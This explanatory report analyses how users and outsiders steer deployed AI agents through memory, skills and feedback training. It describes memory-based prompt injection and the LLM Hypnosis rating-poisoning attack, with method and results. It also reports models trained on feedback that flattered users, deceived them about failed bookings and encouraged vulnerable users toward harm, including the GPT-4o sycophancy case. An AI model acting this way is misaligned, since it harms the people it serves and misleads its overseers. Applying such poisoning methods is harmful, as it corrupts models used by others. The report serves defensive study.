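# How users and outsiders steer what a deployed AI agent learns

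## How a deployed agent changes after release, and who supplies the material

A deployed agent is a language model in real use that can take actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Many agents keep changing after release. They keep notes on past conversations, they load packages of instructions written by outsiders, and some are trained further on how people reacted to their answers. This material often comes from users and from strangers whose web pages and files the agent reads, and these people can end up determining how the agent changes, whatever its developer intended.

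### The state and the update rule

For anyone's influence to last, something has to carry it from one session to the next. A session is one continuous conversation, up to the point where the user closes or resets it. Everything that carries over is the agent's persistent state. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, a security study of agents that write their own memory, use a compact notation for it. They write the state as S = (θ, M), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output) and M for a memory outside the model. When a session C has finished, an update rule F produces the state with which the next session starts:

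S(next) = F(S, C)

Their notation covers weights and memory. This report adds skills, which are stored packages of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task, so that S = (θ, M, K), where K is the set of skills. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes a skill update of the same form, in which one component carries out tasks and a second, the "evolver", rewrites the skill set from a batch of finished tasks. F can therefore run after every session or once over many sessions.

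For an agent that learns nothing, F(S, C) = S. Most learning agents change only part of the state. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts methods by whether they update the acting model's weights or the experience, skills and prompts stored outside it. Yang and colleagues hold θ fixed and study only M. Keeping a log does not count as learning unless the agent's later behaviour draws on it (*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, 2026).

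### Memory

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. Its memory is text that other software saves and later puts back in front of it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop in which the system writes down something from the session, manages what it has stored, and later reads some entries back into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Managing can mean summarising entries, merging duplicates, settling contradictions and deleting.

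The simplest design keeps the agent's memory in a single file. In the setup of *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), the software adds this file to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and the agent can edit it with its ordinary file-writing tool. A second file holds standing tasks. The software runs the agent every 30 minutes by default to carry them out, so stored text can lead to actions while no user is present.

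Two other designs are common, and Yang and colleagues give the update rule for each. A sliding window joins the new session to the old memory and cuts the oldest text once the whole exceeds a length L:

M(next) = Truncate(M ⊕ C, L)

Anything in such a memory disappears after enough new sessions unless something writes it in again. In the other design, retrieval, the system extracts notes from the session, converts each into a vector (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and adds them to a database. When a new request arrives, the system converts that too, compares the direction of its vector with that of each stored one, and puts only the best matches in the context window. If the database holds 3,000 notes and there is room for five, the other 2,995 have no effect on that request. A false note can therefore go unused for months until someone asks a question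 that resembles it.

Du distinguishes three ways to control what an agent's memory holds: fixed rules (such as summarising after a set number of turns or deleting after a set number of days), models that call memory functions when they see fit, and models that developers have trained to manage memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that ChatGPT's 2024 memory relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip, and that since April 2025 a background process has also composed memories from the chat history without any such request. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it.

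A system can store things that nobody told it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw records, corrected records, and general rules that a system abstracts from many records. Du gives the example of a support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement, without a manager having to write it. Condensing also loses information, and Du warns that rare but important instructions, such as a ban on touching the production database, tend to vanish after a few rounds of summary.

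Developers accept these risks because memory helps a great deal. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a test of tasks that depend on earlier sessions, replacing active memory with only a long context window cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

### Skills

Skills reach an agent in two ways: someone installs them, or the agent's own software extracts them from past work.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, packages each skill as a folder. At start-up the agent receives only the skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the main instructions, and it opens other files or runs scripts in the folder only if the task requires them. Only a script's output enters the context window, so the model can run a program without having read its code. Anthropic advises people to treat a skill like installed software and to take skills only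 from sources they trust.

A coding agent may pick up skills from the project folder it is working in, without the user installing them separately, and that folder may be a stranger's project the user has just downloaded. Agent Skills, the documentation site for the format, therefore suggests that software load such skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. The site also records a convention that a project's skill overrides the user's own skill of the same name.

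Skill extraction starts from trajectories, which are records of the request, the agent's actions and what it observed during a single task. The software looks through them for procedures worth keeping and stores those for reuse. When a routine passed a check, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved it as runnable code with a plain-language description, and it combined saved routines for new tasks. An office agent's trajectories would contain emails, web pages and customers' messages, most of which other people write.

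### Weights

Weights change only through training. In preference tuning, people indicate which outputs they approve of, and training adjusts the weights so that such outputs become more likely. A common version has two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

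A one-point lead for answer A then means that about 73% of raters would choose it. In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A developer can also drop the reward model and use reactions directly, for example by counting an accepted suggestion as a reward and a rejected one as a penalty.

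Training spreads a rating's effect over the model's weights and mixes it with the effects of everyone else's ratings, so no separate entry remains that somebody could look up and delete. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts what an agent has absorbed into its weights or prompt templates as the most persistent kind of memory and the hardest to update or audit. The effect may also spread beyond the behaviour that people rated. Anthropic reports in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. However, a developer normally trains on a large pool of sessions at once, so one rater's share of the material is small, though that rater's effect may not be.

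### Why prompt injection normally ends with the session

Prompt injection happens when an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. This is possible because a model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text in one context window. Developers try to teach models to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless someone with authority grants it, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document or search result as information. Both companies are describing intended behaviour and concede that their models do not always follow it.

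When an injection works on an agent without persistent state, the damage is confined to that session. The hostile text is in the context window, which empties when the session closes. The next session starts from the same S as before, so the attacker has to get the agent to read the text again.

An update rule can remove that limit. If F copies the text into M, the agent reads it again in sessions unrelated to the original page, and Yang and colleagues found that this attack works against common memory designs. The text is also no longer marked with its source. Yang and colleagues point out that defences that screen incoming web content miss the text when it returns, because it then comes from the agent's own memory. With a memory file of the kind in *After the Attacker Leaves*, it returns inside the system prompt, so text that had no authority when it entered now appears among the operator's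 instructions.

### Four parties and a test for control

Four kinds of party can supply material. The developer trains the model. The operator, such as a shop that puts the model on its website, deploys it. The user talks to it. A third party only writes content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a skill. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for the customer who builds on its models, whom this report calls the operator. One person can have more than one role, so a programmer who builds an agent for private use is both operator and user.

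OpenAI and Anthropic both rank these parties broadly in this order, with third parties at the bottom. The ranking governs whose instructions the model should follow during a conversation. The update rule is often separate software that runs afterwards, and it may take in a web page as readily as an operator's message. A party with no authority in the conversation can therefore have considerable influence over S.

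A de facto controller is a party whose input in practice determines a lasting change in an agent, whether or not anyone gave it that authority. The following test is a working definition and does not come from the literature. A party has de facto control over a change if

1. the party chooses the input,
2. the update rule admits that input without a decision by the developer or operator, and
3. the state changes lastingly in the direction the party chose.

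The second condition needs care. An operator who switches on memory has chosen to open a channel but has not approved the notes that later come through it. Likewise, an operator who installs a skill for handling refunds has not approved it to copy customers' addresses to its author.

The third condition excludes accidents. *PerMIT* (2026), a proposal for securing agent memory, notes that shared state can contaminate other users without any adversary. A customer's accurate note about British plugs may mislead a customer in Spain, but the first customer didn't intend that and controls nothing. The condition also requires measuring the input's effect, since the agent might have changed in the same way without it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its experiments copied the stored memories or skills before learning and after each of five update opportunities, then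 tested every copy on tasks reserved for that purpose. Comparing two such series, one with the input and one without, would isolate the input's effect.

How many people a change affects is a separate question from who controls it. A note in one customer's private memory affects that customer, but the same note in a store shared by all customers can affect any of them. The reach of a skill may depend on the product. According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2025, a custom skill uploaded to the Claude.ai website was available to one user, while one uploaded through the API was available to everyone in the workspace. New weights affect everyone the developer serves with that model.

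### One support agent, three channels

A hypothetical kitchen appliance shop runs a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and read manufacturers' websites. The agent keeps private notes on each customer and a shared store of solutions that worked. It uses a skill for handling returns, written by an outside author, and its software extracts more skills from successful sessions. Customers can rate each answer, and the ratings go to the developer for training.

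Memory is the easiest part of the agent to influence. For example, a deaf customer asks the shop never to telephone, and the agent makes a private note that it follows in every later session. Another customer insists in chat after chat that the shop refunds kettles without a receipt. If the agent gives in once and files the case under solutions that worked, the next customer returning a kettle can get a refund without a receipt too. Content from web pages can also enter memory. The agent consults a repair guide during one complaint, notes its advice to buy a certain brand of descaler, and recommends that brand to other customers for months. The skill's author can also influence memory by including an instruction about what to write down after each return.

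Customers of this shop cannot install skills, but they can shape the ones the software extracts. Suppose returns go faster and end in friendlier messages when the agent doesn't ask for a photograph of the damage. The extraction step may then store a procedure that omits the photograph. Steps the agent took from a web page are also part of the trajectory and can enter a skill the same way. The author of the returns skill can change it directly. If the shop accepts updates automatically, one new version changes how the agent treats every customer from then on.

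Only customers can influence the weights directly, by rating answers. Customers who approve every answer that contains a discount push the model towards offering discounts, and if the developer trains a common model on the pooled ratings, this also affects shops those customers have never used. The web page and the skill can influence the weights only indirectly, by affecting which answers customers see and can therefore approve.

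By the test above, the deaf customer is a de facto controller. She chose the input, no one at the shop or the developer decided on it, and the state changed in the way she wanted. The shop wanted the memory feature to work this way. OpenAI likewise describes memory as the way ChatGPT learns a user's preferences, projects and constraints, and it gives users a page where they can review and correct what it has learned. These systems are meant to learn from users, so influence alone is not an attack. The customer with the kettle meets the same three conditions, but his note changes how the agent spends the shop's money on other people's returns, and the shop may not find out until it checks its refunds.

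## Crowds of users: Tay in 2016 and GPT-4o in 2025

In March 2016 a crowd of Twitter users set out to make Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their worse impulses, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Ratings from ChatGPT users had helped train the update, but those users were not trying to change the model. Even so, the evidence that users changed the system is better for GPT-4o than for Tay.

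### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps. It imitated a young American woman and was meant to entertain people aged 18 to 24 while Microsoft studied conversation. It was much simpler than today's agents and could only post messages. It gained over 50,000 Twitter followers and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

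A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Users had also found a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever text they gave it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay’s Trespasses* (2025) reports that Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not name the weakness.

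There is little public evidence that users taught Tay to be racist, though people often cite it as an example of this. In many of the worst tweets, Tay was repeating what users had asked it to say, which need not have changed anything it carried into its next conversation. Ethics Unwrapped quotes another exchange, in which a user suggested that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. This too could have happened without any learning, if Tay was drawing on what that user had just written.

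Offensive replies to people who had written nothing offensive are better evidence, and there is at least one. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes an unremarkable conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that Microsoft had built Tay from public data and comedians' material before any user spoke to it, so the reply may have come from those sources.

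Microsoft intended Tay to learn. Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's developers, who told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. It is unclear what the update rule took from those conversations, and how quickly. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, it isn't publicly known whether the repeat function was built in or learned, although other accounts call it built-in.

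The hostile users chose their input, and nobody at Microsoft approved it, so they meet the first two conditions of the test for de facto control. Nobody has proven whether they had a lasting effect on Tay, but they certainly controlled much of its output for part of a day.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI gave its account of the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

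By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for three to five days. OpenAI could undo the change because it still had the old model, but it had to replace the whole model, so it also lost the update's improvements.

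Those improvements had come from reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. The result depends on how much each signal counts. OpenAI's posts give no formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is an answer's score on one signal and each w is that signal's weight.

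The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal's scores haven't changed. With these numbers, that happens whenever thumbs make up more than 37.5% of the total weight.

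OpenAI describes an effect of this kind. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI does not attribute the whole effect to ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they do so broadly. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it says the thumbs reward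 was added in this update. OpenAI reports no comparison of the update with and without that reward.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for deployment tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

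The A/B test was a poor check for this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups can be expected to do well on a test that counts them. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on whether they enjoyed being agreed with.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as reasons to block a release even when the numbers looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback earlier. It was also changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. OpenAI did not commit in either post to leaving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training. In a comment collected in *GPT 4o Sycophancy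 Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said that including them at all was risky.

### An experiment with simulated users

Half a year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had trained models on simulated user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the models learned much worse behaviour than flattery. The main experiments covered four settings and started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all the test situations.

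| Setting | Situation | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful urge and wants approval | Encouraged it, even when it involved theft, violence or drugs |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claimed success, talked the user out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had failed |
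| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote nearly 130,000 opening situations. In each round, the model being trained answered a sample of them while another model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then adjusted the trained model's weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Other methods need people to compare two answers to the same question, which ordinary users rarely do. The researchers repeated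 the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models. Some of it spread to other settings. For example, a model trained only on action advice also consistently lied about bookings.

In these runs, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy talk, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could earn their approval. The model received notes about each user, much like an assistant's stored memories. These notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in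 them while giving the vast majority appropriate advice.

One comparison tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same man. He was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared that exhaustion would cost him his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as willing to look at other ways of handling stress, it congratulated him on the three days and challenged his belief that he needed the drug. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning first, but when it gave harmful advice, the reasoning almost always presented that advice as good for the user, so reading it would not reliably have exposed the problem.

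The model also learned to tell gameable users from others without notes about gullibility. In one test, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model turned harmful faster than it had with those notes. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings.

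#### Vetoes and safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to remove harmful conversations from the training data by having GPT-4o-mini read each one and veto it if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. In one design, GPT-4o-mini answered a general question about harm, and another design added written principles. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and anything above 2 was excluded. A fourth used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no design was best in every case.

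The vetoes failed for different reasons in the two settings. In therapy talk, the veto model removed the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed. In booking assistance, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model often missed this, even though it was shown the failed booking and instructed to treat hidden errors as deception.

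Mixing in safety data helped less. Examples from public safety datasets did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even in runs where they made up as much as 75% of the training material. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. These tests would have missed the targeted behaviour anyway, because with 2% gameable users the model scored no differently after training than before.

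#### How far the result carries over to real users

The users were simulated, and the settings rewarded harmful behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action in the advice setting had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The models were small by present standards. In the basic runs, ratings were also the only reward, whereas at OpenAI they were one signal among several. Williams and colleagues set out to show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, and their results support that, but they did not try to estimate how often it would happen in practice.

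Williams and colleagues published the experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o's update that spring, which involved real users, supports the broader claim that training on user ratings can lead a model to please people in ways that harm them. It doesn't test the claim about targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and did not report whether some kinds of user got worse answers than others. OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse is weak evidence for targeting.

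### Steering without intent

Well-meaning people may reward bad answers because they like to be agreed with. They also rate answers right away, though advice may take months to go wrong, and they can't see everything an agent does. If an agent falsely reports that it booked a flight, the customer may well give it a thumbs-up and learn only at the airport that there is no booking.

Whether such people control the model depends on how strictly we define control. If someone's input only has to determine a lasting change, ChatGPT's users controlled GPT-4o to the extent that their ratings caused the flattery. They did not control it under the stricter test, which also requires the model to change in the direction they chose. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to kind words about her poem has chosen only those words, even if her rating helps lead the model to encourage a stranger's rash decision.

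Users in the A/B test liked the new model, but this is limited evidence that users as a whole chose it, because the testers were judging their own conversations over a short period and couldn't see its responses to other people. Users' reactions after the release were also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. Users as a group therefore gave the model no single direction to follow.

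OpenAI had more control than its users. It chose to count the ratings, decided how much weight to give them, and released the update despite its testers' doubts. It also accepted responsibility for interpreting feedback correctly. But OpenAI did not choose the flattery either. A crowd's ratings can therefore help produce an outcome that nobody wanted, and such a crowd is better described as an influence than a controller.

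The gameable 2% of users in the experiment are worse off than most ChatGPT users were. Their approval trains the model to harm them in particular, and good ratings from the other 98% do not prevent this, because the model can learn a separate response for each group. The other users also have no reason to complain, since their own conversations look normal.

The remedy also depends on users' intent. Microsoft could have blocked the people abusing Tay or switched off the repeat function. ChatGPT's users had done nothing wrong, so OpenAI had nobody to block and instead needed to change what it rewarded and how it tested. People who want a specific behaviour from a model can also use feedback to try to get it. Williams and colleagues think that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model through their feedback to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile.

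## One user's ratings: feedback that changes a model for everyone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could deliberately steer a model by rating its answers. The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit the model's answers or the training data. The attack made a small model favour false statements when it had to pick between two given answers. The effect was usually much weaker when the model answered in its own words.

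The attacker's main difficulty is that he can only reward answers the model gives. Suppose he wants a model to say that the wag, an animal the researchers invented, exists. A model that has never heard of wags will probably say so, which leaves him no false answer to reward. So he writes a prompt that supplies two answers, one true and one false, and asks the model to pick one at random. He gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the false answer and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. If the developer later trains on users' ratings, the training data will include his.

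### How a rating changes the model

The main experiments used KTO, the method with which Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it so that training reduces this loss:

L = average over all ratings of [1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀))]

- f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) measures how much more likely answer y to prompt x has become. Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. If the answer has become twice as likely, r is about 0.69.
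- z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model over all the answers it might give to the prompt.
- β determines how soon further changes stop reducing the loss much. A value of 0.1 works in most cases.
- σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The original method also has separate weights for good and bad ratings. Both are 1 by default, which gives the formula above.

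Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so every rating contributes a loss of 0.5. The model can reduce the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Subtracting z₀ discourages the model from raising r by changing its behaviour across the board, because z₀ then rises too and the loss barely falls. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn exactly what makes an answer desirable. In the attacker's ratings, the false claim separates the upvoted answers from the others. The formula does not depend on whether an answer is true or who rated it.

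### Why the model has to be undecided

Hillel and colleagues want a prompt that makes the planted answer fairly likely but not certain. A simplified case with only two possible answers explains why, though the calculation is not in their paper. Let s be the model's score for the planted answer minus its score for the other one, so that the probability of the planted answer is p = σ(s). An upvote pushes s upwards in proportion to the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. The model gives the planted answer in a share p of attempts, so the expected push per attempt is proportional to

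p × (1 − p)

The expected push is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, where nearly every attempt earns an upvote but the probability can barely rise further. It is equally small at p = 0.01, because only one attempt in a hundred produces anything to upvote. An attacker who also downvotes the other answer, and so rates every reply, doubles the expected push.

The researchers also say that their attack selects prompts for which r starts near zero. But r starts at zero for every answer when training begins from the reference model, so this criterion doesn't distinguish the selected prompts from any others.

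Real models came reasonably close to an even split. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of 150 trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 46.67% of its trials. Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open model used in the main experiments, included it in 68% of replies, sometimes with extra text. The first step of the attack therefore also works on GPT-5, a much stronger model than Zephyr, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

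### From the attacker's prompt to an ordinary question

The attacker gains little if the model makes the false claim only when asked to choose at random, because other people will ask what a wag is. The claim can carry over to that question because the same weights produce both answers, and a change that makes a sentence more likely in one context often makes it more likely in similar ones. Developers rely on this too, since they want ratings of some answers to improve the model's answers to unrated questions.

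In a second variant of the attack, the prompt also contains the ordinary question, so training rewards the planted answer in a context that includes the words other users will type. Hillel and colleagues think this is why the second variant worked better. However, the model could also reduce the loss by learning only which sentence to pick when a prompt asks for a random choice.

Most runs used 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that represented everyone else's ratings. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers assembled the attacker's 200 from prepared answers and assigned the ratings themselves, rather than recording live sessions. After training, they tested the model on questions that did not ask for a random choice.

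| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Free answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, random choice only | 5% | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal, random choice plus question | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal, with direct access to the training data | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
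| Insecure code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The insecure code fetches data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, which lets someone on the network intercept the traffic. In the test with direct access, the researchers put the plain question and the planted answer straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do.

Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, hardly changed after the attack, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed it. Unlike the ChatGPT users whose ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people, the attacker chooses the direction of the change. Where the planted behaviour took hold, he met all three conditions for de facto control, and his change would reach every user of the model.

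#### Problems with the baselines

Several of these figures are hard to interpret without a reliable starting point. The rate for false news was already 34% before the attack because the model tended to accept invented financial headlines, so the attack added about 47 percentage points. Hillel and colleagues give no starting rate when they describe the code test. They present it as a choice between two answers, where chance would give 50%, so a result of 53% does not by itself show that the model had come to prefer insecure code. Their appendix describes a version with three options, where chance would give 33%.

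The paper's two versions also disagree about how much of the training data was poisoned when the 53% was measured. The first, from July 2025, gives 40%, while the later one gives 10%. In the later version, TinyMMLU scores are about 60%, 63% and 70% in different experiments, although the main results all come from Zephyr. This matters less because the claim about general ability depends on the change within each experiment.

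### Choosing an answer and writing one

The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers. A model can assign a higher probability to a false sentence than to a true one and still hardly ever write it, because a free answer can take many other forms. The later version of the paper therefore added open questions and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The researchers agreed with its final verdict in every case they checked by hand.

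With 1,000 to 5,000 rated answers, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, the model returned to its pre-attack answers about the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it produced planted content in 16% of its replies. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives slightly different figures for large volumes of training data: 11% for invented entities and 8% for false news. The 65% in the table above is therefore not an estimate of the share of users who would be told that wags exist.

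When an attacker could write training examples directly, 200 poisoned examples changed 93% of free answers, whereas 5,000 of the attacker's ratings changed 16%. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also studied this kind of direct attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, their backdoors worked in at least 82% of test cases, even when the model answered open questions. These results suggest that the small number of ratings was not the main obstacle. The rating attack lost most of its strength when the prompt changed from asking for a random choice to asking the plain question.

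Insecure code is the exception, since 60% of the free solutions contained the flaw after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already sometimes does than accept a new concept that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, this attack is a greater threat to people who use coding assistants than to people who ask for facts. The starting rate is missing here too, so the model may have written such code quite often before the attack.

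The later version also tests the attack with direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It reports 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in free answers, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far below 65%, so the experiment shows at most that the attack has some effect under DPO.

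### How many ratings are enough

Hillel and colleagues argue that a single person's ratings can affect a model even when mixed with everyone else's. They varied the number of poisoned and ordinary examples separately in the false-news test and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 10,000 ordinary examples in the mix, the model still preferred the planted news 73% of the time.

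The number of poisoned examples this took is unclear. The first version gives 1,000. The later version describes the ratio as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 examples. One person could give 100 ratings in an afternoon, but 1,000 would take several days or help from others.

The researchers' explanation is that poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does nothing to cancel that push. Theoretical work gives a less alarming picture. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified model trained with DPO, in which the attacker reverses the verdicts on existing pairs. Each reversal shifts the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by a fixed vector no longer than 2β. Let g be the gradient that the clean data would produce at the attacker's target.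 He then needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals to cancel it, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 40, for example, that makes at least 200. The paper also cites a result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset.

Both findings can be right, because the resistance depends on what the clean data is about. Other people's ratings of recipes and essays don't contradict a claim about wags, so adding more of them barely helps. But if thousands of people rate answers about the same stock market index, the attacker has to outweigh them, so he needs more ratings as theirs increase. One person's ratings should therefore have the most influence on subjects that few others ask about.

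These results don't show how many ratings it would take to change a commercial model. Zephyr is a small model from 2023, although the researchers also ran checks on Qwen 2.5-7B. A public dataset is a poor substitute for the users of a real product, some of whom would ask about the same things as the attacker and rate the answers honestly. The attacker's ratings were also the only training signal on the subject they covered. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals, and a signal for correct answers would have worked against a false claim about the stock market.

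It is also unknown how long the change would last. Hillel and colleagues call it durable but do not report testing the model after further training on clean data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested an attack on an image-and-text model over five passes through the training data. The attack remained effective throughout, with a success rate of about 80% on one task. But 8% of the data was poisoned in every pass, so this doesn't show whether the effect lasts after an attacker stops.

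### Poison in more than one stage of training

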